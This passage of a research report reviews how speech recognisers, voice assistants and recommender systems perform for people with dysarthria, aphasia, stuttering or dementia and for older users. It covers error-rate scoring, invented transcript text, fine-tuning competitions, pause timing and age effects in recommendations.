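Toyin and colleagues had predicted this from the models' designs. An autoregressive model favours text that reads naturally, so it tends to remove repetitions, while a CTC model follows the sounds more closely and tends to keep the repetitions. The same broad pattern appeared among NVIDIA models trained on the same data, which suggests that design is at least partly responsible.

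The Speech Accessibility Project avoids choosing between the two in its competitions. It compares each result with both transcripts and keeps the lower error rate, up to a maximum of 100%:

WER = min(100%, errors against verbatim / words in verbatim, errors against intended / words in intended)

In the therapy example, the verbatim transcript has eight words and the intended one, "I had therapy", has three. A recogniser that returned either version exactly would have an error rate of 0%. If only the verbatim version counted, "I had therapy" would have an error rate of 62.5%, because five of the eight words are missing. Accepting both versions is fair to software built for either purpose.

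The competition's scoring can also be too generous. Canary's output, "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", has six errors against the intended transcript, a WER of 200%. Against the verbatim transcript, its WER is only 50%, because "I", "had" and two uses of "the" happen to match. The competition would record the 50%, even though the output is missing the only word that mattered.

People who stutter do not all want the same kind of transcript. Mujtaba and colleagues scored their tests against transcripts without stutters, but acknowledge that some speakers may want theirs kept. The six people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues consulted all preferred the cleaned version. A product could let each user choose between the two. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, reviewed the research and surveyed 70 people, including adults who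 stutter and speech therapists. They conclude that the field does not systematically base its priorities or its tests on what these people need.

### Aphasia and invented text

Besides the higher error rates for speakers with aphasia, Mei and colleagues found sentences that Whisper had invented. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by members of the same team, examined such inventions in detail. It ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper in April and May 2023.

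The researchers ran the same recordings through Whisper twice, because invented text usually changes from one run to the next. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time and something about dipping sticks in egg wash the second. The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 recordings. It appeared in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the rest. The true rates are probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that was the same both times.

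Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. After one speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". Long silences seem to be part of the cause, since recordings with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce invented text. About 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no clear speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

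OpenAI updated Whisper in November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test that December, only 12 of the 187 recordings still had invented text in their transcripts, though 9 of the 12 came from people with aphasia. Transcripts of the same recordings from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI contained no comparable inventions. The researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

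That conclusion is out of date. Moure and colleagues counted transcripts with more errors than the speaker had said words, a rough sign of invented or runaway text. Across ten models from several companies, the share of such transcripts ranged from 2.6% to 28% when the prompt included no clinical details. The highest figure is misleading because it came from NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, which mostly added comments about the recording and stopped doing so when told to transcribe. The rates cannot be compared with Whisper's 1.4% average in 2023, since the speakers and the definition differ. But they show that the fault has spread beyond one company as developers have turned to language models for transcription.

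### What happens when developers train on these voices

Until recently, researchers had little dysarthric speech for training recognition systems. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 2008 to 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for standard tests of dysarthric speech recognition had 16 speakers and 22 hours of audio. Over those years, the lowest error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for dysarthric speech and to a fifth for other speech, so the relative gap grew.

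The Speech Accessibility Project has since collected far more, and in 2025 it held a competition using 415 hours of speech from 524 people who had Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or who had had a stroke. The organisers ranked the teams on recordings of 50 speakers who were not in the training data, saying sentences that were not in it either, so a system could not succeed by memorising a voice or a script.

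The baseline, Whisper large-v2 with no extra training, had a WER of 17.82%. Twelve of the 22 teams beat it, and the winner reached 8.11%. The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, further trained Parakeet, a freely available NVIDIA model, on the project's recordings cut into sentences, then averaged several versions of the result. "So far, we've only tested a simple approach," the team's leader, Kaito Takahashi, told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025).

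Moure and colleagues got a similar improvement with a different model, Voxtral-Small. Further training cut its WER from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in the training data, so the gain is not limited to one team or one model.

In the competition's final test, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 22.81%, five percentage points higher than the older large-v2. However, its transcripts preserved meaning about as well by the competition's other measure.

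That measure, the semantic score, is an attempt to count what WER misses:

Semantic score = 0.40 × logical agreement + 0.28 × similarity of meaning + 0.32 × similarity of sound

Software calculates all three parts by comparing the recogniser's text with the correct transcript. Zheng and colleagues chose the weights to match the judgements of six people who had rated how well they could understand the speaker's meaning from various transcripts. They give the example of someone who asks "how do you spell exercise":

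| Recogniser's text | WER | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| "how do you feel exercise" | 20% | 42% |
| "how to spell exercise" | 40% | 90% |

An assistant could answer the second version correctly, although it has twice as many errors. Such cases are uncommon enough that the two measures ranked the competing systems in almost the same order, with a correlation of −0.96. Alsayegh and Masood found a similar pattern on TORGO, where only 1.2% of transcripts with at least half the words wrong kept most of their meaning by a similar measure. A semantic score therefore helps in judging individual commands, but a recogniser with a very high WER will usually score badly on meaning too.

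The competition's results may not apply to every speech disability. People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training audio and 76% of the test audio, because the project recruited only them for most of 2023. Parkinson's typically makes speech quiet, flat and breathy, while cerebral palsy often makes it slurred and strained. The final test had too few speakers with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke for the organisers to report those groups' results separately. The project did not set out to recruit deaf speakers or people who stutter, so its scores are weak evidence of how well speech recognition works for them.

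Error rates varied widely even among people with the same condition. The winning system's average word error rate was 9.6% for speakers with Parkinson's disease, but the standard deviation was 14 points, so some of them had rates far above the average.

### A harder test in 2026

The project's second competition has a more varied group of speakers. Of the 193 people in its hidden test sets, 66 have ALS, 58 have cerebral palsy and only 13 have Parkinson's disease. The main measure is now the character error rate (CER), the share of characters a recogniser gets wrong. The Speech Accessibility Project chose it because it agrees better with human judgement and gives some credit for a nearly correct word. Scoring still uses whichever of the two transcripts gives the lower error rate.

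Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, again trained Parakeet on the project's recordings, which reduced the character error rate (CER) on the first hidden test set from the official baseline of 15.26% to 7.81%. The word error rate (WER) fell from 21.53% to 11.69%. *CANDOR* (2026) reports a CER of 9.91% and a WER of 14.03% for another entry. The winning entry in 2025 had a lower WER, 8.11%, but that year's mix of speakers was probably easier.

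The competition also has a track for live transcription, which an assistant or a captioning service would need. Nguyen and colleagues entered systems that ran on ordinary processors and had a CER of about 8%. Their faster entries typically took 0.4 seconds to show a first stable word and about half a second to finish after the speaker stopped. Live transcription can therefore be quick on modest equipment without being inaccurate.

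Nguyen and colleagues also provide the best evidence on who benefits. They tested a version of their system on 124 new speakers and sorted them by how well Whisper understood them, which is a rough substitute for a clinical assessment. For sentences that were not in the training data, the results were:

| Group | Speakers | CER before training | CER after training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
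| Mild | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderate | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Severe | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severe | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Training helped the people whose speech was recognized worst the most, both in percentage points and as a share of their errors, but their error rate was still 16 times that of the mild group. In a smaller set of 41 speakers, the best entry trained without their recordings had a character error rate of about 5% for Parkinson's disease and ALS, 7% for Down syndrome, and 8.5% for cerebral palsy and stroke, though the stroke figure is based on four people.

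Tests that reuse sentences from the training data can make a system look much more accurate than it is. For new speakers, the CER was 2.6% on sentences that other people had said in the training data and 6.4% on sentences that were not in it. Part of the difference arose because the familiar sentences were shorter, but a clear gap remained when Nguyen and colleagues matched recordings by length.

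### From competitions to products

Better models in a competition help users only when companies put similar ones into products, as Microsoft has done. The Speech Accessibility Project, which Microsoft helps fund, reports that its recordings improved the accuracy of Microsoft's Azure speech service by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability. Microsoft also ran its standard tests on typical speech to make sure that accuracy there did not fall. The announcement doesn't include error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the service has become.

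Other companies' products differ widely in accuracy. *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us about the future*, published in July 2026 by Zoom's chief technology officer, Xuedong Huang, compares several on the project's recordings. Zoom's own service had a word error rate of 5.7%, against 12% for Microsoft's best, 13% for AssemblyAI's, 17% for Deepgram's and 22% for OpenAI's live transcription model.

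Zoom ran this test itself and came first. Huang says the company did no tuning for the benchmark, but does not say whether its training data included the project's recordings, which any company can apply to use. Still, the rivals' figures are similar to those of untrained models in the 2025 competition, and well above those of the winning university team. The speakers in the two tests may differ, but several large suppliers had apparently not yet made full use of a known remedy.

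### Recognisers for one person

Developers can also adapt a recogniser to an individual user's speech. Early systems needed many recordings and a separately trained model for each user. Moure and colleagues describe a newer method, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gives a general model a few examples of the person's speech at the moment of use. This would spare users much of the effort of recording themselves. The method had a WER of about 5% on the project's recordings, lower than the 2025 winner's.

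Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest how much training on a person's own recordings might help. The character error rate was only 0.75% when people repeated sentences they had recorded for training. For the 30 speakers the model understood worst, it was 6% on repeated sentences and 29% on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing the worst-understood speakers exaggerates this contrast. The repeated recordings also came from the same sessions as the training data, whereas a person's voice may sound different on a bad day or a year later.

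Apple has taken this idea further by abandoning full transcription. *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* describes a system that compares what a person says with a small set of phrases that person has recorded. In a test with 32 people with dysarthria, it improved recall, the share of phrases correctly detected, by 60% relative to a commercial recogniser, and it worked regardless of severity. Accuracy fell as the number of phrases grew, but with 50 phrases the system still beat ordinary speech recognition. Fifty phrases are too few for writing an email but enough to control the lights and television and to call for help.

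### How much of the failure could companies avoid?

Teams in the two competitions removed about half of the errors by training free models on existing recordings, and the first winner called its method simple. Microsoft's experience suggests that a company can do this without harming its other customers. Some faults take even less work to fix. A short instruction prevented most of GPT-4o's drift into other languages.

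The five large technology companies that joined the project could also hardly say they did not know, since Zheng and colleagues include employees of all five. A high error rate for someone with moderate dysarthria was perhaps excusable in 2020, when researchers had recordings of so few people, but it is much less excusable now.

Speech recognition works less well for people with the most severe impairments. Nguyen and colleagues trained their model on about 950 hours of impaired speech from more than 1,100 people, and it still got 31% of characters wrong for the very severe group. They say nobody has tested whether the remaining error rates are good enough for practical use, but dictation with that many errors would need constant correction. More recordings might help, since severe speech is scarce even in this collection. Only 21 of the 11,218 recordings that Moure and colleagues used came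 from people clinicians rated as severely affected.

The TORGO results show that eight services on sale in September 2025 failed people with severe dysarthria, but not that every possible service would have. What human listeners can understand is a fairer limit. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jordan Green and others in which personalised recognisers outperformed human listeners on short phrases, so software may still work for someone whom strangers struggle to understand.

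What companies can reasonably provide therefore depends on the task. No current system can reliably transcribe dictation from everyone with severe dysarthria, so this failure alone doesn't show that a company is neglecting those users. But existing methods can produce an assistant that recognizes 50 commands chosen and recorded by its owner, so a company that sells voice control for the home without this option has a much weaker excuse.

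## How well do voice assistants work for older adults?

Most older people have neither dysarthria nor aphasia, so the high error rates for those conditions are a poor guide to how well a voice assistant works for a healthy 75-year-old. The available tests suggest that healthy ageing raises error rates only slightly, at least until the mid-eighties, but that dementia can raise them a lot. Transcription tests don't measure whether an assistant can judge when a person has finished speaking, or whether the user can remember what it can do and how to ask, and both are needed to use one.

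### Does age alone cause errors?

Older voices tend to be quieter, slower and less steady, according to *WildElder* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Any of these changes could make words harder to recognise, but they have little effect in middle age. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on about 16,400 English recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. All nine made fewer errors for people in their fifties than for those in their twenties. Whisper large-v3, for example, got 9.7% of words wrong for the older group and 13.4% for the younger one.

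The age groups were not matched for accent or recording quality, so the older speakers' advantage may have nothing to do with age. An uneven mix of speakers also distorts the age results on the Fair-speech dataset, where people aged 46 to 65 were the worst-served group for two of the three Whisper models and the best-served for both of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Neither comparison included anyone over 65.

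The best evidence that older people face little or no gap in accuracy comes from the Netherlands. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 200 Common Voice recordings of Dutch speakers aged 60 and over. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate (WER) of 4%, the same as OpenAI reports for Dutch speakers of all ages. Mistral's Voxtral had a WER of 5%, compared with a published 6% for all ages.

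Conversation is harder to transcribe than text read aloud. The same researchers recorded ten people aged 65 and over talking to Welzijn.AI, a chatbot that asks about health and daily life. Whisper large-v3 again did best, with a WER of 12%, or 6% when the researchers ignored punctuation, capitals and words like "um". That is a good result, but the recordings total only 11 minutes, and no younger people took part for comparison. The researchers also made their reference transcripts by correcting Whisper large-v3's output, which may have favoured that model.

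Despite a good average, there were some baffling mistakes on short answers. When one person said "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), an older Whisper model produced a Dutch sentence thanking the listener for watching, probably because it was trained on video transcripts. Voxtral turned "goedemiddag" ("good afternoon") into words meaning "green the medallion".

A Whisper model that other researchers had tuned on older Dutch speakers did worse than the general one, with a WER of 14% against 6% in the chatbot conversations. Training on older voices therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. It did help with Mandarin, where Wang and colleagues cut one model's character error rate from 16.4% to 13.5% by tuning it on speech from older people's online videos. They then broke down the tuned model's results by age:

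| Age | Sentences tested | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 12.9% |
| 75–80 | 383 | 16.2% |
| 80–85 | 380 | 12.8% |
| 85–90 | 130 | 20.1% |
| 90–95 | 30 | 24.4% |

The error rate was no higher for people in their early eighties than for those in their early seventies, although it was higher for those in their late seventies. It rose markedly after 85, which a single band for everyone over 70 would have hidden. The figure for people over 90 is very uncertain because it is based on only 30 sentences. The videos also don't show which speakers were healthy, so illness may explain part of the increase. The gap between men (16.9%) and women (10.4%) was larger than most of the differences between age groups.

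### Dementia and mild cognitive impairment

Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, separated the effect of age from that of dementia. They used recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to an Amazon Alexa over Zoom, such as "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light." Thirty had normal cognition, 25 had dementia, and 28 had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that sometimes leads to dementia. The researchers ran the recordings through the small and medium versions of the speech recogniser Whisper, not Amazon's recogniser.

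The average word error rate was about 12% for people with normal cognition, 14% for people with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for people with dementia. The difference between mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition was not statistically significant. The higher rate for people with dementia remained significant after adjusting for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice technology.

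Age itself had no significant effect. The best estimate was that the error rate rose by 1.4 percentage points per decade of age, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of nearly 5. The study therefore rules out a large effect of age among these speakers, but not a modest one.

The medium model made fewer errors than the small one for everyone, and the improvement was largest for people with dementia. If Cohn and colleagues coded the two models in the usual way, their regression implies that dementia added about 22 points to the word error rate with the small model and 6 with the medium one. A larger model might narrow the gap further, but they chose these two because they can run privately on a laptop.

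Error rates also varied by type of command. People with dementia had especially high error rates when controlling devices, but roughly the same rates as everyone else when setting reminders. Many device commands were very short, such as "Alexa, play jazz", where one wrong word is a third of the command. Even so, someone living alone would use commands like these to control the lights.

Cohn and colleagues then looked for features of the voice that predicted errors. Recordings had more errors when the speech was quieter, when it had more shimmer (unsteadiness in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next), and when a smaller share of the recording was silence. All three were more common in the dementia group, but a typical difference between recordings in any one of them was associated with only one or two points of WER. People with dementia also spoke more slowly, and slow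 speech caused more trouble for the small model than for the medium one.

People with dementia paused less, which is surprising because they usually pause more in conversation. The researchers suggest that these participants may have left too short a gap after "Alexa". Reading a script also removes the main reason to pause, since speakers don't have to find a word or decide what to say next.

Cohn and colleagues therefore consider their figures a conservative estimate of people's difficulties in daily life. They also left out people with severe impairment and two people with dementia who had trouble saying "Alexa," the wake word that makes the device start listening. Both exclusions make the results look better. The finding of no MCI gap is also uncertain, because the recordings' creators identified MCI from a screening score instead of a clinical diagnosis. All the speakers lived in the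 United States and spoke English.

Error rates are higher when people with dementia speak freely. In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) tested Whisper mostly on people describing a picture or retelling a story. The medium model had a word error rate of 39% and the small model 48%. When a person spoke too quietly, Whisper sometimes returned nothing.

Training on about 11 hours of speech from people with dementia cut those error rates to 24% and 28% for speakers who were not in the training data. Part of the gain came from teaching the models to transcribe "uh" and "um", which ordinary Whisper omits. But the recordings contain only three or four of these a minute, so most of the improvement must have come from recognising other words. A modest amount of suitable data also removed a large share of the errors for speakers with dysarthria.

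*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that in homes, a microphone across the room often has trouble picking up speech over a television or radio. It recommends that devices ask for confirmation before any action that affects safety, and offer a tablet as an alternative to speech.

### How does an assistant know that someone has finished?

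A voice assistant can recognise every word and still reply before the person has finished speaking. In the simplest design, software labels each fraction of a second of sound as speech or silence. A timer starts when speech stops and resets if the person resumes. If the silence reaches a fixed limit, often half a second, the assistant treats the request as complete and answers.

Using a silence timer to detect when someone has finished speaking fails because people also pause mid-turn. Addlesee and Eshghi (2024), in *You have interrupted me again!*, report that these pauses are on average longer than the gaps between speakers. Human listeners avoid interrupting because they can tell from the words and tone that a sentence is unfinished, which a timer can't detect.

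In the video calls between six Turkish speakers studied in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), 297 of the 633 pauses within a turn lasted longer than half a second. The speakers took 578 turns, so a voice assistant with a half-second limit would have wrongly treated a speaker as finished about once every two turns. These were ordinary conversations, and people with dementia pause more often and for longer.

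A longer silence limit prevents interruptions but delays every reply. An assistant that needs 0.7 seconds for processing will answer after 1.2 seconds with a half-second limit and 3.7 seconds with a three-second limit. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets a target of less than a second in total for a clinical voice system, because longer delays start to feel disruptive.

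Newer conversational models listen while they speak, and some use more than a timer to decide when to reply. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, tested several of them on 30 sentences with a pause of 1.5 seconds in the middle:

| System | Spoke during the pause | Typical delay before replying to a finished question |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional system with a half-second limit | 100% | 1.1 seconds |
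| Google's Gemini Live | 54% | 1.1 seconds |
| OpenAI's GPT-Live | 23% | 1.2 seconds |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime | 13% | 1.5 seconds |

The newer systems interrupted much less than the conventional one, but part of the difference was due to delay. According to its server's record, GPT-Live started speaking during 28 of the 30 pauses. The connection added about 1.5 seconds, so most of these interruptions reached the user after the sentence had resumed. A faster connection would make it interrupt more. He and colleagues could not check this for GPT-Realtime or Gemini Live.

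Some models also interrupted often in other tests. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 recordings of real people making requests with natural hesitations. GPT-Realtime interrupted least often, in 13.5% of cases, and Ultravox most often, in 47.9%. GPT-Realtime completed 70% of requests with hesitations such as a repeated "um", but only 56% of those with silent pauses. In *SPEARBench* (2026), most models never interrupted, but GPT-realtime-2 did in 23.6% of samples, usually for less than half a second.

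These results don't show how often the assistants cut off older people, because He and colleagues used synthetic voices and the *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* results are not broken down by age. But slower speakers would probably be cut off more often, since 1.5 seconds is a short pause for someone searching for a word.

The limit is easy to change. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, built an assistant for older adults on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Realtime and set its limit to three seconds to allow for slower speech and longer pauses. Even with current speech recognition, companies could let customers adjust the limit in a settings menu or, as Cohn and colleagues suggest, press a button to start and stop recording.

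Addlesee and Eshghi propose another remedy for the interruptions that remain. If someone says "What's the population of" and stops, the assistant could ask "Of where?" instead of guessing or giving up. They collected 3,000 follow-up questions like this from people and used them to test language models. Only the larger models could produce suitable follow-up questions, and only after seeing examples. The test used artificially shortened questions, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a person with dementia who has forgotten what they were asking.

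### Finding and remembering commands

A smart speaker without a screen has no menu, so users have to find out what it can do and remember how to ask for it. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues (2026) look back on studies that placed a Google Home with 26 older people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners for ten weeks each. Participants mostly used functions that needed no setup, such as entertainment. More useful functions, such as reminders, largely depended on the care partner.

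These voice assistants predated large language models and recognised only requests that fitted a fixed pattern. Older participants tended to speak to them as they would to a person, which caused errors. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the device replied, "I don't know how to help with that". Care partners often took over using the device instead of continuing to teach the commands.

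A company that measured success by the number of interactions would have mistaken much of this trouble for popularity. Some of the most active participants were unhappy because they were repeating requests that had failed. In a 20-week trial of medication reminders with seven of the pairs, about 38% of interactions came from misunderstandings. People asked why they had received a reminder, or said they had already taken the pill, and the device could not respond sensibly.

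Current assistants accept much freer wording, so people have less need to memorise commands. Zubatiy and colleagues are testing an Alexa-based assistant that uses a language model and starts conversations itself, but the study is at an early stage. Even when an assistant uses a language model, a person with dementia may still forget the wake word. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* describes IntraVox, a system that uses motion, light and other sensors to trigger the assistant without a spoken command.

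Hearing loss can make it harder for an assistant to understand a user and for the user to hear its reply. Addlesee and Eshghi note that people who lose their hearing early in life may pronounce words in ways that assistants misunderstand. Someone who becomes hard of hearing at 75 may speak clearly but miss the reply, and none of the transcription or timing tests measures whether the user heard the answer. A screen helps, because a speaker without one can only repeat the reply or play it louder. Welzijn.AI displays its conversations and also reads its replies aloud.

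### Do older people give up, or do they benefit?

Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that people who encounter errors when they first use a voice system are less likely to keep using it, even if it later improves. Errors in the first week would therefore do more harm than the average error rate suggests. However, the cited studies did not focus on older people, so they don't show that older users give up sooner than others.

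Many older people probably also want to use voice. Cohn and colleagues cite a 2015 smartphone study as evidence that older adults tend to prefer speaking to typing, though they give no figures. Speech avoids small text and fiddly buttons. Addlesee and Eshghi report that touchscreens can lead people with dementia to stop using a system.

The strongest numbers come from a three-day study by Viranda and colleagues, in which 80 older adults completed 473 spoken sessions with the assistant at home, almost six each. The sessions covered topics such as memory, mood and physical activity, and averaged six minutes and 19 turns. Participants rated the assistant favourably for ease of use and said they intended to use such a system. Three days is too short to show whether they would have kept using it, and the study had no comparison group with a shorter silence limit. But it shows that older people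 can hold long spoken conversations with a current model when its designers allow for the way they speak.

People with dementia can benefit too. *Enhancing prompt perception in dementia* describes trials in which participants used Amazon Echo and Google Home to build routines, ask the time, get help with crosswords and set reminders. The devices worked best for people who saw a use for them. Family carers also gain. Addlesee and Eshghi give the example of an assistant repeating the weather forecast 15 times, which could test a carer's patience. Some care partners in Zubatiy and colleagues' study felt relief once they had set up a function that worked, even though the devices often failed.

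## Do recommender systems and personalised feeds serve older and disabled users worse?

Users rarely notice a poor recommendation, so researchers look for unequal service by comparing many users' recommendations with what those users chose. They have done this for age, although few of the people they studied were over 65. They mostly lack the data to do it for disability, and much of the available evidence comes from blind people who believe that TikTok hides their videos.

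### How other people's choices become a recommendation

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the choices of people with similar records. It doesn't need to know anything about the songs or about the user's age. Suppose a very small music service wants to recommend an artist to Rosa, who has played the Beatles, Joan Baez and Pete Seeger. It first measures how similar each of the other listeners is to her, by dividing the number of artists both have played by the number that either has played:

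| Listener | Has played | Similarity to Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The Beatles, Adele, Taylor Swift | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Ben | The Beatles, Adele, Drake | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Cem | The Beatles, Adele, Taylor Swift | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Dora | Joan Baez, Pete Seeger, Odetta | 2/4 = 0.5 |

It then scores each artist Rosa hasn't played by adding up the similarities of the listeners who have:

Adele: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6

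Odetta: 0.5

Taylor Swift: 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

Drake: 0.2

The service recommends Adele first, although Dora, whose taste is by far the closest to Rosa's, has never played Adele. Three people who share only the Beatles with Rosa together outweigh Dora. This is popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular, even when they suit the user badly. If one more listener with Dora's tastes joined, Odetta's score would rise to 1.0 and she would come first. The quality of Rosa's recommendations therefore depends on how many people like her use the service.

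Larger services usually use software that learns a set of numbers for each user and each item, rather than comparing users in pairs. It predicts a strong preference where the two sets match well. The software still learns from everyone's records at once, so people who leave more records have more influence on it. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) that very active users can therefore dominate the training, and that everyone else gets worse recommendations.

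### How researchers score a ranked list

To test a recommender, researchers usually hide some of each person's past choices, have the system rank items using the rest, and see where the hidden choices appear in the ranking. A common score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for a good item near the top of the list:

DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible list)

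Here i is a position in the list, and relᵢ is 1 if the person chose the item there and 0 otherwise. Suppose Rosa also plays Odetta, and the researchers hid this from the system. The system put Odetta second, so the DCG is 1 / log₂(3), or 0.63. The best possible list would put Odetta first, for a DCG of 1, so the NDCG is also 0.63. For a person with two hidden choices, a list of five with those choices in first and third place has an NDCG of 0.92. Moving them to fourth and fifth place lowers it to 0.50, although the list still contains both.

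Under NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, a system gets credit only for recommending items the person found anyway. If a listener would have loved an artist she never came across, recommending that artist counts as a mistake. The score is therefore less reliable for people a service has already treated badly, because their past choices partly reflect what it showed them.

### Do recommendations get worse with age?

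Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared how useful recommendations were for people of different ages and genders, using one music dataset and one film dataset. Usefulness differed between demographic groups in both. Larger groups sometimes got better recommendations, but not always, so group size can't fully explain the differences. The researchers also warn that popularity bias affects the tests themselves. A system can score well by recommending hits to everyone, because popular items often appear among the choices hidden from it for testing.

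Neophytou and colleagues repeated and extended this work with listening records from the music service Last.fm and ratings from the film site MovieLens. They found that the usefulness of recommendations fell steadily with users' age. Because the older age brackets contained fewer people, they also divided users into equal-sized groups, and usefulness still fell with age.

In that comparison, the oldest Last.fm group starts at age 34, because the groups were equal in size and Last.fm had few older users. A 70-year-old listener is in the same group as a 35-year-old, so the result mostly describes the difference between teenagers and adults approaching middle age. The original age brackets don't help much, because the top one in MovieLens covers everyone aged 56 and over.

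Making the groups equal in size also doesn't give every user the same number of similar users. The youngest group covers only a few years of age and the oldest covers decades, so the system has fewer users close in age to a typical member of the oldest group to learn from. This matters if tastes vary with age. Schedl and Bauer (2017) found in *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* that music tastes do, particularly in genre.

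How much a person used the service predicted the quality of recommendations better than age did. Of the listeners aged 34 and over, 24% were in the lowest usage band, compared with 11% of those aged 18 and under. The popularity of the music a person played was another strong predictor. Part of the apparent age gap may therefore come from differences in how much people listen or how mainstream their tastes are. If light use causes poor recommendations, rather than the reverse, a company could improve recommendations for many older people by serving light users better, without knowing anyone's age.

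The data are also old. The MovieLens ratings date from 2000 and the Last.fm records from about 2008. People over 65 who used either site then were early adopters, and may have had little in common with those who use streaming services now. Researchers still rely on these datasets because few other public ones include users' ages.

Newer research on age and recommendations often looks at children, another small group in the standard data. Ungruh (2025) reports that under-18s make up 8% of users in a newer Last.fm dataset and 4% in MovieLens. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (2025) describes earlier tests in which most algorithms matched children's musical preferences reasonably well, but a few drifted towards the tastes of the adult majority. The same could happen to older people, but it probably depends on the algorithm, so a result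 from one recommender may not apply to another.

### A search engine with mostly older users

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) did not find that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, served older users worse. The study used Microsoft's own records of 32 million results pages that 4 million Americans viewed on desktop and laptop computers during two weeks in February 2016. People aged 55 to 74 were the largest age group, at 45% of users, and those aged 18 to 34 made up 13%.

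The researchers used four signs of satisfaction. For example, a user who rewords a query was probably unhappy with the first results, and one who stays on a page for more than 30 seconds probably found it useful. Older users appeared more satisfied on all four measures, but they also made easier searches. About 30% of their queries were attempts to reach a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users'.

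To control for differences in what people were looking for, Mehrotra and colleagues compared people who had typed the same query, seen the same results and ended on the same page. Most of the age gap disappeared. The method controls for those differences well, but it includes only successful searches, and mostly popular ones. It would leave out an older person who tried several times to find an obscure benefit form and gave up.

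They therefore tried two other methods. The first, a statistical model that allowed for each query's topic and difficulty, still showed slightly better results for older users, especially on difficult queries. The second took pairs of people of different ages who had typed the same query and estimated which person was more satisfied. It was slightly more often the older one, but the odds were never more uneven than 56 to 44 for any combination of ages. This method gave similar results for a competing search engine.

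Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that even this small advantage is not real. If older people read more slowly, they will pass the 30-second mark more often, whether or not they have found what they wanted. The same problem could affect other services, because many use the time people spend on an item to decide what to show them next.

The audit suggests that a ranking system need not serve older people worse, at least where they are numerous and can type what they want. It is weaker evidence about feeds, which must infer what users want. The researchers excluded everyone over 74. They also removed people whose search history didn't fit their stated age, which would have ruled out some older people with unusual interests. Four of the six researchers worked for Microsoft, so the company was largely auditing its own product.

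### Telling a language model the user's age

Some newer recommenders use a large language model, which can suggest films from a written description of what a person has watched. The description may include the person's age, so the model may respond with a stereotype. But a change in the recommendations is not necessarily unfair, since age can also be a useful clue. Deldjoo and Nazary (2024), in *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness*, propose judging the change by whether it helps the user:

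ΔB = B(recommendations with age) − B(recommendations without age)

B measures benefit, for example by whether the list includes films the person went on to watch. If a 70-year-old loves horror films and the model switches to gentle period dramas when given their age, ΔB will be negative, but it will be positive if the dramas suit them better.

Deldjoo and Nazary tested this on 80 MovieLens users. They had the model make recommendations without mentioning age, with every user described as young, and with every user described as old. They repeated the test under six conditions, which varied the number of examples in the prompt and the choice of past films. The difference between the "young" and "old" results was statistically significant in only one of the six conditions.

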